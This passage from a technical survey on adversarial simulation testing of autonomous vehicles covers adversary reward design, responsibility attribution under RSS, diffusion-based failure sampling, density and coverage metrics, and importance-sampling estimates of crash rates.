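The adversarial part, $r_{\text{adv}}$, rewards the adversary for staying close to the tested vehicle, slowing it down, braking hard within 6 metres of it and blocking its way. The efficiency part, $r_{\text{eff}}$, rewards normal progress. The penalty applies when the adversary leaves the road. The two $\omega$ values are fixed weights. As $\alpha$ rises, the adversary gives up more of its own progress to obstruct the tested vehicle.

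The collision term subtracts one point from the adversary's reward when $\alpha$ is at most $3\pi/20$ and adds one point when $\alpha$ is larger. Guo and colleagues write that the adversary's goal is not to cause collisions, but this reward encourages collisions at three of the five levels they tested. The table gives results for an intersection without traffic lights.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
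|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on obstruction, $\sin\alpha$ | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Reward for a collision | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Collisions, rule-based policy | 2% | 0% | 28% | 96% | 98% |
| Collisions, learned policy | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% | 96% |
| Collisions, learned policy with memory | 30% | 24% | 32% | 98% | 98% |

The setting clearly works as a control, but it helps little in ranking the policies. At levels 4 and 5, all three crash almost every time. Guo and colleagues consider the policy with memory the most robust, yet it crashed in 30% of runs at the mildest level, where the other two hardly crashed. The learned policy's result at level 3 is also unstable, since a separate experiment with the same policy, level and type of intersection gave 96% instead of 44%.

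The intensity levels are not tied to real traffic either, so a tester cannot tell from them whether level 4 drivers are common, rare or non-existent. AST, by contrast, scores a disturbance by its likelihood under a disturbance model, and a tester can at least ask whether that model is right.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

All three designs restrict how the other vehicle moves, but even ordinary movements can cause an unavoidable crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that a collision is valid evidence against a driving policy only if the policy was responsible for it. Otherwise, the test mixes crashes the policy should have avoided with crashes that no reasonable driving could have prevented.

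The crosswalk test has this problem, since the pedestrian was to blame in two of its three scenarios. Koren and colleagues proposed counting only collisions for which the car was responsible.

Likelihood penalties reduce the problem but don't solve it. With them, a crash scores better when the pedestrian drifts into the car's path than when the pedestrian sprints into it. But in the crosswalk test, a run without a collision received a penalty of at least 10,000 points, while the least likely collision found by deep reinforcement learning received only 62. The search will therefore return almost any unavoidable crash if it finds no other kind. Such results are likely to become more common as driving policies improve, because fewer avoidable crashes will be left to find.

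Kuutti and colleagues made a similar criticism of an earlier adversary that drove into the tested car from behind at high speed. Their design prevents this by keeping the adversary in front. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use the reward to discourage ramming. Their adversary earns 1 point if only the tested car crashes and 0.5 if both crash, and it loses 1 point if it crashes alone. It therefore scores higher by surviving, but it could still earn the full point by forcing the tested car into a third vehicle. They report that the tested policy earned less reward against this adversary, but give no collision rates.

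### A formal rule for distance and blame

The best-known formal model of responsibility is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). No driver can rule out every crash. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy highway cannot stop the cars around it from hitting it. RSS therefore requires a car never to cause a crash and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others, as the legal duty of care requires of human drivers.

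The model formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give and you do not take, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, a following car at speed $v_r$ behind a car at speed $v_f$ must keep a distance of at least

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

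Here $\rho$ is the follower's response time, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is the most it may accelerate during that time, $b_{\min}$ is how hard it must brake afterwards, and $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking it must expect from the car ahead. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance the follower travels before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car ahead.

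Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour), as in the highway test. Assume a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 5 metres per second squared for the follower and 6 for the lead car. These values are only illustrative, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set them.

$$d_{\min} = 15 + 0.25 + \frac{31^2}{10} - \frac{30^2}{12} = 15 + 0.25 + 96.1 - 75 \approx 36 \text{ metres}$$

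If the gap falls below 36 metres, the situation is dangerous, and the follower has half a second before it must brake at 5 m/s² or more. If it doesn't and hits the lead car, it is responsible. If it brakes as required and still hits the lead car, the lead car must have braked harder than 6 m/s², and the follower is not responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower that always responds this way never hits the car ahead, as long as that car stays within the assumed braking limit and does not reverse.

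The followers in the highway test aimed for a 2-second headway, which is 60 metres at this speed. That is ample room on a dry road, so a follower that closes the gap by accelerating towards a slowing car is at fault. But Kuutti and colleagues also varied the road's friction, and on the most slippery roads a car can only brake at about 4 m/s². If the lead car can still brake at 6 m/s², the follower needs just over 60 metres to avoid a collision. In that case, the lead car may have caused some of the collisions, although Kuutti and colleagues treat every collision as evidence of a weakness in the follower.

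The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance at 30 metres per second |
|---|---|
| None | 36 metres |
| Response time of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 58 metres |
| Follower brakes at 4 instead of 5 | 60 metres |
| Lead car may brake at 8 instead of 6 | 55 metres |
| Lead car may stop instantly | 111 metres |

A car following at 50 metres is at a safe distance in the first row and too close in all the others. If $b_{\max}$ is too low, cars that follow too closely are not at fault under the model. If it is very high, cars have to leave gaps so large that normal traffic becomes impossible.

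Guo and colleagues also use RSS, and record a decision failure when the tested vehicle does not yield to an adversary that has the right of way. But they give the right of way to an adversary turning left across the tested vehicle's path if it enters the intersection first. This conflicts with the RSS rule that drivers must not take the right of way, and it can put the blame on the tested vehicle when the adversary has cut it off. Even by this measure, many collisions were not the tested vehicle's fault. On a highway at level 5, 80% of runs ended in a collision, but only 34% counted as decision failures.

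### Putting blame and variety into the search

In their 2019 study, Corso and colleagues added RSS to AST, as Koren and colleagues had suggested. At each step, the rules classify the car's behaviour as proper or improper. Let $f_{\text{imp}}(\tau)$ be the fraction of improper steps in a run $\tau$. The failure event then becomes

$$E_{\text{RSS}} = \{\tau : \tau \text{ ends in a collision and } f_{\text{imp}}(\tau) > f_{\text{crit}}\}$$

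where the tester chooses the threshold $f_{\text{crit}}$. A pedestrian who runs into a stopped car no longer earns the adversary the reward for a failure.

Corso and colleagues also replaced the distance in the penalty for unsuccessful runs, which became $-\alpha - \beta f_{\text{imp}}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants ($\alpha$ is unrelated to the intensity setting above). They assumed that runs with more improper driving were closer to a collision, and wanted to guide the search towards them. But the printed formula gives these runs a larger penalty, so the sign of the last term is probably a misprint.

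They trained two adversaries on a crosswalk with a single pedestrian, one with the original reward and one with the RSS reward, then sampled 1,000 runs from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions. With the RSS reward, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In a typical collision under the original reward, the pedestrian walked into the side of a car that was slowing down. In one under the RSS reward, sensor errors kept the car from braking at all for a pedestrian in front of it, which is a problem engineers can work on.

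The study's other addition addresses AST's tendency to find the same failure repeatedly. It splits each path into $n$ segments, takes the centre $c^i$ of each, and measures how different two paths are by the average distance between matching centres:

$$D(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert c_1^i - c_2^i \right\rVert$$

A new failure earns a reward proportional to its average distance from the best failures found so far. Corso and colleagues tested this reward separately, with tree search and a harder scene in which two cars approached a crosswalk and a pedestrian started from each side. They counted it as a failure when a car came too close to a pedestrian or the other car.

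| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilar paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car drives too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car drives too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

In all 25 failures under the original reward, the lead car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian moved into the car. The new dissimilarity reward has no blame term, but it produced 10 failures that may reveal weaknesses in the policy. The pedestrian was still at fault in most of the failures, and the study did not combine the two additions. The dissimilarity reward can also score an unusual path above a more probable one, so the best-scoring failure is no longer necessarily the most likely.

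### Could braking have prevented the crash?

A tester can also ignore blame and ask whether the tested vehicle could physically have avoided the collision. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) examines the two seconds before each crash. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in that time, the vehicle had at least 5 metres of free space to the side, or if the clear distance ahead was greater than

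$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6.5} + 1.5$$

where 6.5 metres per second squared is the assumed maximum braking and 1.5 metres is a safety margin. For the crosswalk car at 11.2 metres per second, this gives about 11 metres.

This test excuses very few crashes. Suppose a pedestrian leaps in front of that car when it is 5 metres away. Two seconds before the impact, the car was 22 metres from the crash site. That is more than 11 metres, so the collision counts as avoidable, even though the road ahead was clear then and the car had no reason to brake. The test also counts a collision as avoidable whenever a car hits a pedestrian while driving at a constant speed between about 1 and 25 metres per second. *Teach-to-Crash* itself treats the result as only weak evidence of a correctable weakness.

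A stricter check would start when the pedestrian first moves towards the road and allow for a response time. With a half-second response time, the crosswalk car needs almost 17 metres to stop instead of 11. The pedestrian's leap at 5 metres would then correctly count as unavoidable.

AdvSim's ban on paths that would hit the human-driven car also ensures that a crash is avoidable, because the human driver's original path remains free and gives the tested vehicle at least one safe option. But the ban excludes many fair tests. If a car merges in front of the tested vehicle and brakes, the original path may lead into that car. AdvSim never produces such a scene, even though a competent driver would avoid the crash by slowing down.

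### Failures that a filter can hide

Some scenario generators filter by type of crash. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) produces only front impacts and sideswipes, because the tested vehicle is likely to be at fault in those crashes. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) instructs a language model not to write scenarios in which the tested vehicle is hit from behind.

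Such a filter hides unnecessary braking. If the driving policy brakes hard for debris that isn't there and another car runs into it, the driver behind may be legally at fault, but the policy has a defect. RSS also misses this defect, because it allows the car ahead to brake for any reason as long as it stays within $b_{\max}$. The injuries to test drivers from sudden braking show that this defect matters even without a collision.

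The second generator also excludes head-on collisions. The example given is an oncoming driver who misjudges a gap and turns left across the tested vehicle's path. The turning driver is to blame, but a cautious driver might slow down on seeing a car waiting to turn, and a tester may want to know whether the policy does the same.

RSS can also miss failures of anticipation. With the parameters that Corso and colleagues chose, the crosswalk car needs about 9 metres to stop. Suppose a pedestrian waiting at the kerb steps out when the car is 8 metres away. Because the car was already too close to stop when the sideways gap became unsafe, the rules they used only require it not to move sideways towards her. A car that continues straight without braking therefore counts as behaving properly, although full braking would reduce the speed at which it hits her from 11 metres per second to about 4.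 The filter treats the two outcomes alike, and it takes no account of whether the car should have slowed down earlier for someone waiting at a crosswalk. Corso and colleagues used only the rules for sideways and forward distance, so the rest of RSS might catch some of these cases.

Testers could avoid these losses by counting every collision during the search and assigning blame afterwards. People could then examine each case, but the search may find only pedestrians who walk into stopped cars, as it did in all 25 cases above. Counting every collision also makes simulated failure rates easier to compare with the crash rates from Waymo and IIHS, which include crashes that other drivers caused. Leaving those crashes out of the simulated rate would make a driving policy look safer than it is.

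## How can a search find many kinds of failure?

The crosswalk search that returned 25 versions of a pedestrian moving into a car shows *mode collapse*, a search's tendency to return the same kind of failure repeatedly. Rewarding dissimilar paths produced more variety in that search, but a developer can't use the results to estimate how common each kind of failure is. That requires a sample of failures in the proportions in which they would really occur.

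### Why the search settles on one failure

Mode collapse happens because AST's reward is highest for the most probable failure path. Once the search has found that path, any other failure scores worse.

In the earlier toy case, failure path B occurs in 40 runs out of 100,000, C in 30 and A in 1. An adversary that always produces B gets an average log-probability of −7.82, while one that produces all three in their natural proportions gets −8.00. Training therefore pushes the adversary towards producing only B, even though C is three quarters as likely.

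The reward has no term for variety. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable a random choice is. It is 0 for an adversary that always picks B and 0.75 for the natural mixture. Adding entropy to the average log-probability gives −7.82 for B alone and −7.25 for the mixture, so the mixture now scores higher than B alone, and no other mixture of the three paths scores higher still. Some reinforcement learning algorithms include an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, but it doesn't guarantee variety. Warner and colleagues used one, and AST still collapsed on their commercial truck planner, where a sampling method called DiFS found more varied failures.

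Training makes the problem worse. If the first few crashes happen to be of type C, the algorithm makes C more frequent in the next batch of runs and everything else less frequent. The search may then never reach B.

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on a simulated lunar lander. Noisy sensors can make the lander miss its landing pad on either side. After training, 91% of AST's runs ended in failure, but only 3% of the real failures in a reference set were close to one that AST found. A search that found every miss on one side should have scored about 50%, so AST's failures had collapsed to a range much narrower than one side.

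A developer could find different kinds of failure one at a time by repairing the failure that AST finds and searching again. However, each repair requires a new search, and the method stops working when the most likely failure can't be repaired, such as when a pedestrian runs into a stopped car.

### The failure distribution

Let $\rho(x)$ be the smallest distance between the vehicles during a run with disturbances $x$. Delecki and colleagues call this the robustness of the run, and a failure occurs when it falls to a limit $r_{\text{fail}}$, such as zero for a collision. The failure distribution is

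$$p^{*}(x) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\rho(x) \le r_{\text{fail}}]\; p(x)}{\int \mathbb{1}[\rho(x') \le r_{\text{fail}}]\; p(x')\, dx'}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so it removes every run without a failure. The denominator is the total failure probability, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities sum to one.

A tester can sample from this distribution exactly by running Monte Carlo simulations and keeping the failures. The only obstacle is the number of runs this takes. The methods below are meant to build a generator that produces the same mixture of failures in far fewer runs.

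### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) approaches the failures in stages:

1. It draws disturbance sequences from a bell curve, which at first is the disturbance model itself.
2. It simulates each sequence and records the smallest distance between the vehicles.
3. It keeps a fixed share of the runs, for example the tenth in which the vehicles came closest.
4. It moves and reshapes the bell curve to fit the runs it kept, giving more weight to those that the disturbance model makes more likely. Then it starts again with the new curve.

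The stages let the method reach very rare events because no single round has to produce anything rarer than one run in ten. If the tenth of runs that come closest to failure in one round become typical of the next, six rounds are enough to reach events with a probability of one in a million.

The bell curve also limits the method because it has only one peak. Suppose a car crashes if the sensor places another vehicle at least 3 metres too far left or at least 3 metres too far right. These errors average close to zero, where the car does not crash. A single curve must either cover both sides and waste most of its samples in the middle, or cover one side and miss the other. Delecki and colleagues gave CEM two bell curves, but it still covered less than half of the reference failures on test problems with two kinds of failure. A tester would also have to guess how many curves to use.

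### Diffusion-based failure sampling

*Diffusion-based failure sampling* (DiFS) keeps the staged approach but replaces the bell curve with a denoising diffusion model, the type of neural network used in many image generators.

To train such a model, the computer takes a known example, here a sequence of sensor errors, and adds a little random noise to it many times over. Each step follows

$$x_k = \sqrt{1-\beta_k}\; x_{k-1} + \sqrt{\beta_k}\; z$$

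where $z$ is fresh noise from a standard bell curve and $\beta_k$ sets the amount. With $\beta_k = 0.01$, a step shrinks every number by half a percent and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After hundreds of steps, nothing recognisable remains of the original sequence. The network learns to undo one step at a time. To generate a new sequence, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

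This method handles several kinds of failure because the network only has to learn which small correction makes a noisy sequence look more like the examples, rather than describe the whole distribution with one formula. Different starting noise then leads to different kinds of failure.

DiFS also gives the network a target distance between the vehicles, so it can learn from near misses before it has any crashes to learn from. The algorithm works as follows:

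1. It draws sequences from the disturbance model, simulates them, and trains the network on the results.
2. It picks target distances between zero and a cut-off, and the network generates a sequence for each.
3. It simulates these sequences and records how close the vehicles actually came.
4. It lowers the cut-off so that a fixed share of the new runs falls below it.
5. It adds the new runs to all earlier ones and retrains the network on every run below the cut-off. It then returns to step 2, until the cut-off reaches zero or stops falling.

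On a simple two-dimensional problem, the version with target distances needed four rounds on average, compared with eight for a version without them. On the lunar lander, fewer of the trained DiFS model's runs failed than AST's (67% against 91%), but its failures covered 88% of the reference set, while AST's covered 3%.

DiFS uses the disturbance model only in step 1. After that, it never checks how likely a generated sequence is, so it relies on the network to preserve the right proportions, and small errors can build up from round to round. Only a comparison with ordinary simulation can show whether the final mixture is right.

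### The intersection study

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for a car at a four-way intersection. The tested car arrives from the south and leaves by one of the other three roads. A second car arrives from any of the four roads, and the tested car doesn't know whether it will turn or go straight. The Intelligent Driver Model controls both cars' speeds.

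At each of 23 steps, the tested car receives the other car's relative position and velocity with four random errors, so a whole run involves 92 errors. This version also gives the network the starting positions and velocities, whereas the original DiFS assumed a fixed start. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model for each road that the other car could come from.

To build the reference set, they ran ordinary Monte Carlo simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks.

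| Second car comes from | Monte Carlo runs | Failures found | Monte Carlo failure rate | CEM failure rate | Diffusion model failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 0.000145% | 0% | 21.34% |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 0.00217% | 0.69% | 0.94% |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 0.00925% | 1.38% | 1.60% |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 0.0757% | 1.30% | 0.48% |

When both cars come from the south, random simulation needs about 690,000 runs for each failure and the trained model needs about five, an improvement of roughly 147,000 times. The improvement is about 430 times in the west scenario, 170 times in the east and only six times in the north. These figures exclude training, which took 16 hours for the south and 90 hours for the north, so a tester might do just as well with random simulation in the north scenario.

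The rarest failures were the easiest to generate, probably because two cars on the same road are in each other's way whatever turns they take later. From the other directions, a sequence of sensor errors may cause a crash only if the cars happen to choose routes that cross, which the errors don't control. Wang and colleagues found that the south failures were widely scattered, with no dominant kind. CEM found none of these failures, which they attribute to its bell curve.

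The rates are not estimates of real crash risk. Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise to get a reasonable failure rate, not to match a real sensor, and the Intelligent Driver Model is much simpler than commercial driving software.

They then compared over 1,000 generated failures per scenario with the reference set, using two scores called density and coverage.

| Second car comes from | Density, CEM | Density, diffusion model | Coverage, CEM | Coverage, diffusion model |
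|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | none | 0.90 | none | 0.80 |
| West | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| East | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| North | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

The diffusion model scored higher than CEM on both density and coverage in every scenario. In the north scenario, CEM crashed the car more often but kept producing a kind of crash that is rare in the reference set. In the west scenario, the diffusion model generated no failure near more than half of the reference failures, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that it achieves high density and coverage in all scenarios is too generous there.

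### What density and coverage measure

Both scores come from Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, who developed them for generated images. Around each of the $N$ reference samples $X_i$, they draw a sphere $B_i$ that reaches to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. With $M$ generated samples $Y_j$,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[Y_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{some } Y_j \in B_i]$$

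Density counts how many spheres each generated failure falls into, so it is higher when the generated failures resemble common ones. Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one generated failure.

A perfect sampler has an expected density of 1, though a sampler that concentrates on the most crowded regions can score higher. Delecki and colleagues used $k=5$ and equal numbers of generated and reference failures, so a sphere is empty only if the five failures nearest its centre all come from the reference set. For a perfect sampler, the chance of this is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%, so its expected coverage is about 0.97.

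Suppose the toy case has a reference set of 1,000 failures of three clearly separate types: 563 of type B, 423 of type C and 14 of type A.

| Sampler produces | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All three types in the right proportions | 1 | 0.97 |
| B and C only | 1 | 0.96 |
| B only | 1 | 0.56 |

Density doesn't detect mode collapse at all here. Coverage falls noticeably when C is missing but hardly changes when A is missing, although A could be the most serious defect of the three. A model with a coverage of 0.43 may have missed one common kind of failure completely or found only part of every kind, so the figure doesn't mean that it found 43% of the kinds.

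Coverage is much more informative than the failure rate alone. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) compressed the 1,000 denoising steps of each intersection model into one, which cut the time to generate 1,000 sequences from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. In the north scenario, coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20 even though the failure rate rose from 0.48% to 2.3%.

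The scores also depend on what the tester compares. Naeem and colleagues scored the same computer-generated handwritten digits with two sets of image features and got densities of 0.047 and 0.491. The intersection study compared the vehicles' paths, so two crashes with similar paths but different causes count as alike, and an unimportant difference in path can make a failure count as missed. In the south scenario, some of the paths the model missed were unusual only because the cars steered strangely after they collided.

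Later work has found further problems. In a test in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), coverage stayed at 1 while the variety of the generated samples increased considerably, and density was badly biased with 10,000 samples or fewer. *Position* (2025) ran simple sanity checks on the available measures of realism and variety, and every measure failed many of the checks. These problems probably don't reverse the comparison with CEM, where coverage differed by nearly a factor of two or more in every scenario, but they are a good reason not to treat 0.80 as a precise measurement.

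### Looking for missing kinds without a reference set

The intersection study needed over 770 million runs to build a reference set for checking its method, which is meant to make that many runs unnecessary. A tester with a better driving policy or a slower simulator can't build such a set.

Even a reference set can miss rare kinds of failure. If a kind doesn't appear among 1,028 failures drawn independently from the true failure distribution, it makes up at most about 0.3% of all failures, with 95% confidence, by the 3-divided-by-$n$ rule. The rule doesn't apply to failures sampled from a trained model, because the model may never produce certain kinds.

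One way to find more kinds of failure is to divide the situations before the search begins. Wang and colleagues first tried a single model for all four directions, but north failures soon dominated its training data and it missed the others. Even a sampler that drew failures in their true proportions would have had much the same problem. If the second car came from each direction equally often, 87% of all failures would be north failures and only about 2 in 1,000 would be south failures. Using a separate model for each direction solved this, but only because the researchers knew those categories in advance.

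A tester can also count the kinds of failure that a search finds. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for generating driving tests, groups similar failures automatically, and reduced about 200 distinct failures per driving system to about 12 patterns. Its guided search found slightly more patterns than random search, but the difference was not statistically significant. A tester can compare the counts from two searches without a reference set, and can see which patterns one search found and the other missed. There may still be patterns that neither search can reach, even if both find the same ones.

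In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reserve some tests for random sampling so that any failure can be found. They draw most tests from starting situations that a network predicts will lead to failure, and the rest, 20% in the recommended setting, from the natural distribution. They write that this guarantees full coverage of the failures, but the guarantee holds only for unlimited testing. Their experiments used 150,000 tests, of which about 30,000 would be random. If the network overlooks a failure that occurs on average once in a million random tests, 30,000 of them have only a 3% chance of finding it.

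Yang and colleagues tested the method on two simple games and a walking robot, not on cars. In one game, raising the random share from zero to half helped the network recognise more of the failures, but only 15% of its failure predictions were then correct, down from 35%. To measure this, they again needed a reference set, this time of 200,000 tests with known outcomes.

Some testers, such as government agencies, can afford only a handful of runs with the real vehicle. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, choose 5, 10 or 20 fixed tests for them in advance. They use several surrogates, which are simplified driving models that stand in for the unknown vehicle, and look for the tests $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ that give

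$$\min_{x_1,\ldots,x_n}\; \max_{m}\; \left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, P_m(\text{crash} \mid x_i) - \mu_m\right|$$

Here $P_m(\text{crash} \mid x_i)$ is the chance that surrogate $m$ crashes in test $x_i$, $\mu_m$ is its true crash rate, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The method chooses tests that minimize the largest gap, across all surrogates, between the weighted result and the true crash rate. Because it picks all the tests together, it avoids the near-duplicate tests that random sampling often produces.

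This makes the tests varied, but the result is an estimated crash rate, not a list of the ways the vehicle fails. The limit on the error also holds only if the real vehicle behaves like a weighted average of the surrogates. If every surrogate brakes for pedestrians at the kerb, nothing in the method favours including a test with such a pedestrian, and a vehicle that ignores them could pass all 20 tests.

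## How is a real failure rate recovered from tests that force failures?

A test that provokes crashes produces a crash rate far above the real one. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) simulated highway traffic in which other cars occasionally made dangerous moves on purpose. One tested vehicle had an accident in 4.6% of its 400-metre runs, or about one every 5 miles. In ordinary simulated traffic, the same vehicle had one accident every 1.54 million miles.

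The 4.6% depends on the adversary as much as on the vehicle. For example, changing Guo and colleagues' intensity setting raised a single policy's collisions from 2% to 98% of runs. To recover the real rate, the tester has to know how much more often the adversary produces each failure than real traffic would.

### Giving each failure a weight

As before, $p(x)$ is the probability of a sequence of disturbances $x$ under the disturbance model. Let $q(x)$ be its probability under the sampling distribution, which the adversary uses to produce failures more often. The failure probability is then

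$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ fails}] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ fails}]$$

The second sum only multiplies and divides by $q(x)$, so the total stays the same. But it is now an average over runs drawn from $q$, which the tester can estimate from $n$ adversarial runs:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}[x_i \text{ fails}], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

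Importance sampling counts each failure as $w$ failures instead of one. Suppose an adversary in the earlier toy case crashes the car in 90% of runs, with the crashes divided among the three failure paths as follows.

| Failure path | Probability under the disturbance model | Probability under the adversary | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
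| B | 0.0004 | 0.5 | 0.0008 | 0.0004 |
| C | 0.0003 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

The contributions add up to 0.00071, the true rate of 71 in 100,000. An adversary with different sampling probabilities would crash the car more or less often, but its weights would also change, so the average would still be 0.00071.

The method also works for disturbances that vary continuously, because the ratio of two densities is an ordinary number that can serve as a weight.

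The adversary must be able to produce every failure that the disturbance model can. If it never produces path C, the estimate settles at 41 in 100,000 no matter how many runs the tester adds, and nothing in the results shows that C is missing. An adversary that has converged on one kind of failure, as AST's often does, is therefore unsuitable as a sampling distribution.

### How many runs the estimate needs

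The estimate varies from one set of runs to the next. For independent runs, its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{P}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[w^2\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right] - P_{\text{fail}}^2\right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average over runs drawn from $q$. If the standard error should be a fraction $r$ of the true rate, the tester needs

$$n = \frac{1}{r^2}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[w^2\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ fails}]\right]}{P_{\text{fail}}^2} - 1\right)$$

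Suppose the failure rate is one in a million and the tester wants a relative error of 10%, so $r = 0.1$. In random simulation every weight is 1, so the average in the formula is $P_{\text{fail}}$ and the fraction is a million. The tester therefore needs about 100 million runs, which contain about 100 failures.

Now suppose a sampling distribution fails in 10% of runs and every failure has a weight of 1 in 100,000. The estimate is still correct, because 0.1 × 0.00001 is one in a million. The average of the squared weights is $0.1 \times 10^{-10} = 10^{-11}$. Dividing by $P_{\text{fail}}^2 = 10^{-12}$ gives 10, so $n = (10 - 1)/0.01 = 900$. About 90 of these 900 runs fail, and random simulation would need about 110,000 times as many runs.

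The best sampling distribution is the failure distribution. Every run drawn from it would fail and have a weight of exactly $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single run would give the failure rate. But calculating that weight requires already knowing the failure rate.

### One heavily weighted failure can ruin the estimate

The 900 runs are enough only because all the weights are equal. Suppose the vehicle also has a second kind of failure, as common as the first, so the true failure rate is two in a million. The adversary has hardly learned to produce this second kind, so it appears in only 1 of 100,000 adversarial runs. Each such failure then has a weight of 0.1, which is 10,000 times the weight of a failure of the first kind.

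| What happens in 900 runs | How often | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| The second kind does not appear | 99.1% | About 1 in a million |
| The second kind appears once | 0.9% | About 112 in a million |

The estimate is correct on average, but any single set of 900 runs gives either half the true rate or 56 times the true rate. When it gives half, the error bar is also misleading, because the tester calculates it from the same 900 runs and gets about 10%. Reducing the real error to 10% would take 2.5 million runs.

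Adversarial testing can need more runs than random simulation. If the adversary produces the second kind of failure only once in 100 million runs, less often than ordinary traffic does, each such failure has a weight of 100. The tester then needs 2.5 billion runs, compared with 50 million for random simulation.

As a safeguard, testers often draw a share $\varepsilon$ of the runs from the disturbance model itself. This keeps every weight at or below $1/\varepsilon$, so they never need more than about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many runs as with random simulation.

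Long runs create another problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. Suppose a crosswalk run has 100 steps, with four sensor errors per step. If the adversary shifts each of these 400 errors by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the shifts are unrelated to the crash, the number of runs needed rises by a factor of $e^{16}$, or about 9 million. Adversaries that make many small changes therefore produce poor sampling distributions.

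### Lane changes in Michigan

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, kept runs short by testing a single manoeuvre, in which a slower car cuts in ahead of the tested vehicle. Three numbers describe each run: the speed of the car that cuts in, the gap, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it closes.

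The researchers took these numbers from 403,581 lane changes recorded by 98 instrumented cars around Ann Arbor. They fitted probability curves to the gaps and collision times, then used the cross-entropy method to shift the curves towards more dangerous cut-ins. They tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency braking system modelled roughly on a 2011 Volvo's. They ran each test until the margin of error was 20% with 80% confidence.

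| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Miles of accelerated testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict (the vehicles come too close) | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Most of the gain for conflicts comes from skipping the driving between lane changes, which random simulation of lane changes also does. On the road, a relevant lane change occurred every 7.64 miles, while a simulated one covered about 70 metres. Skipping the miles in between accounts for a factor of about 170. Importance sampling adds a factor of 16, since it needed 364 lane changes and random simulation needed 5,900.

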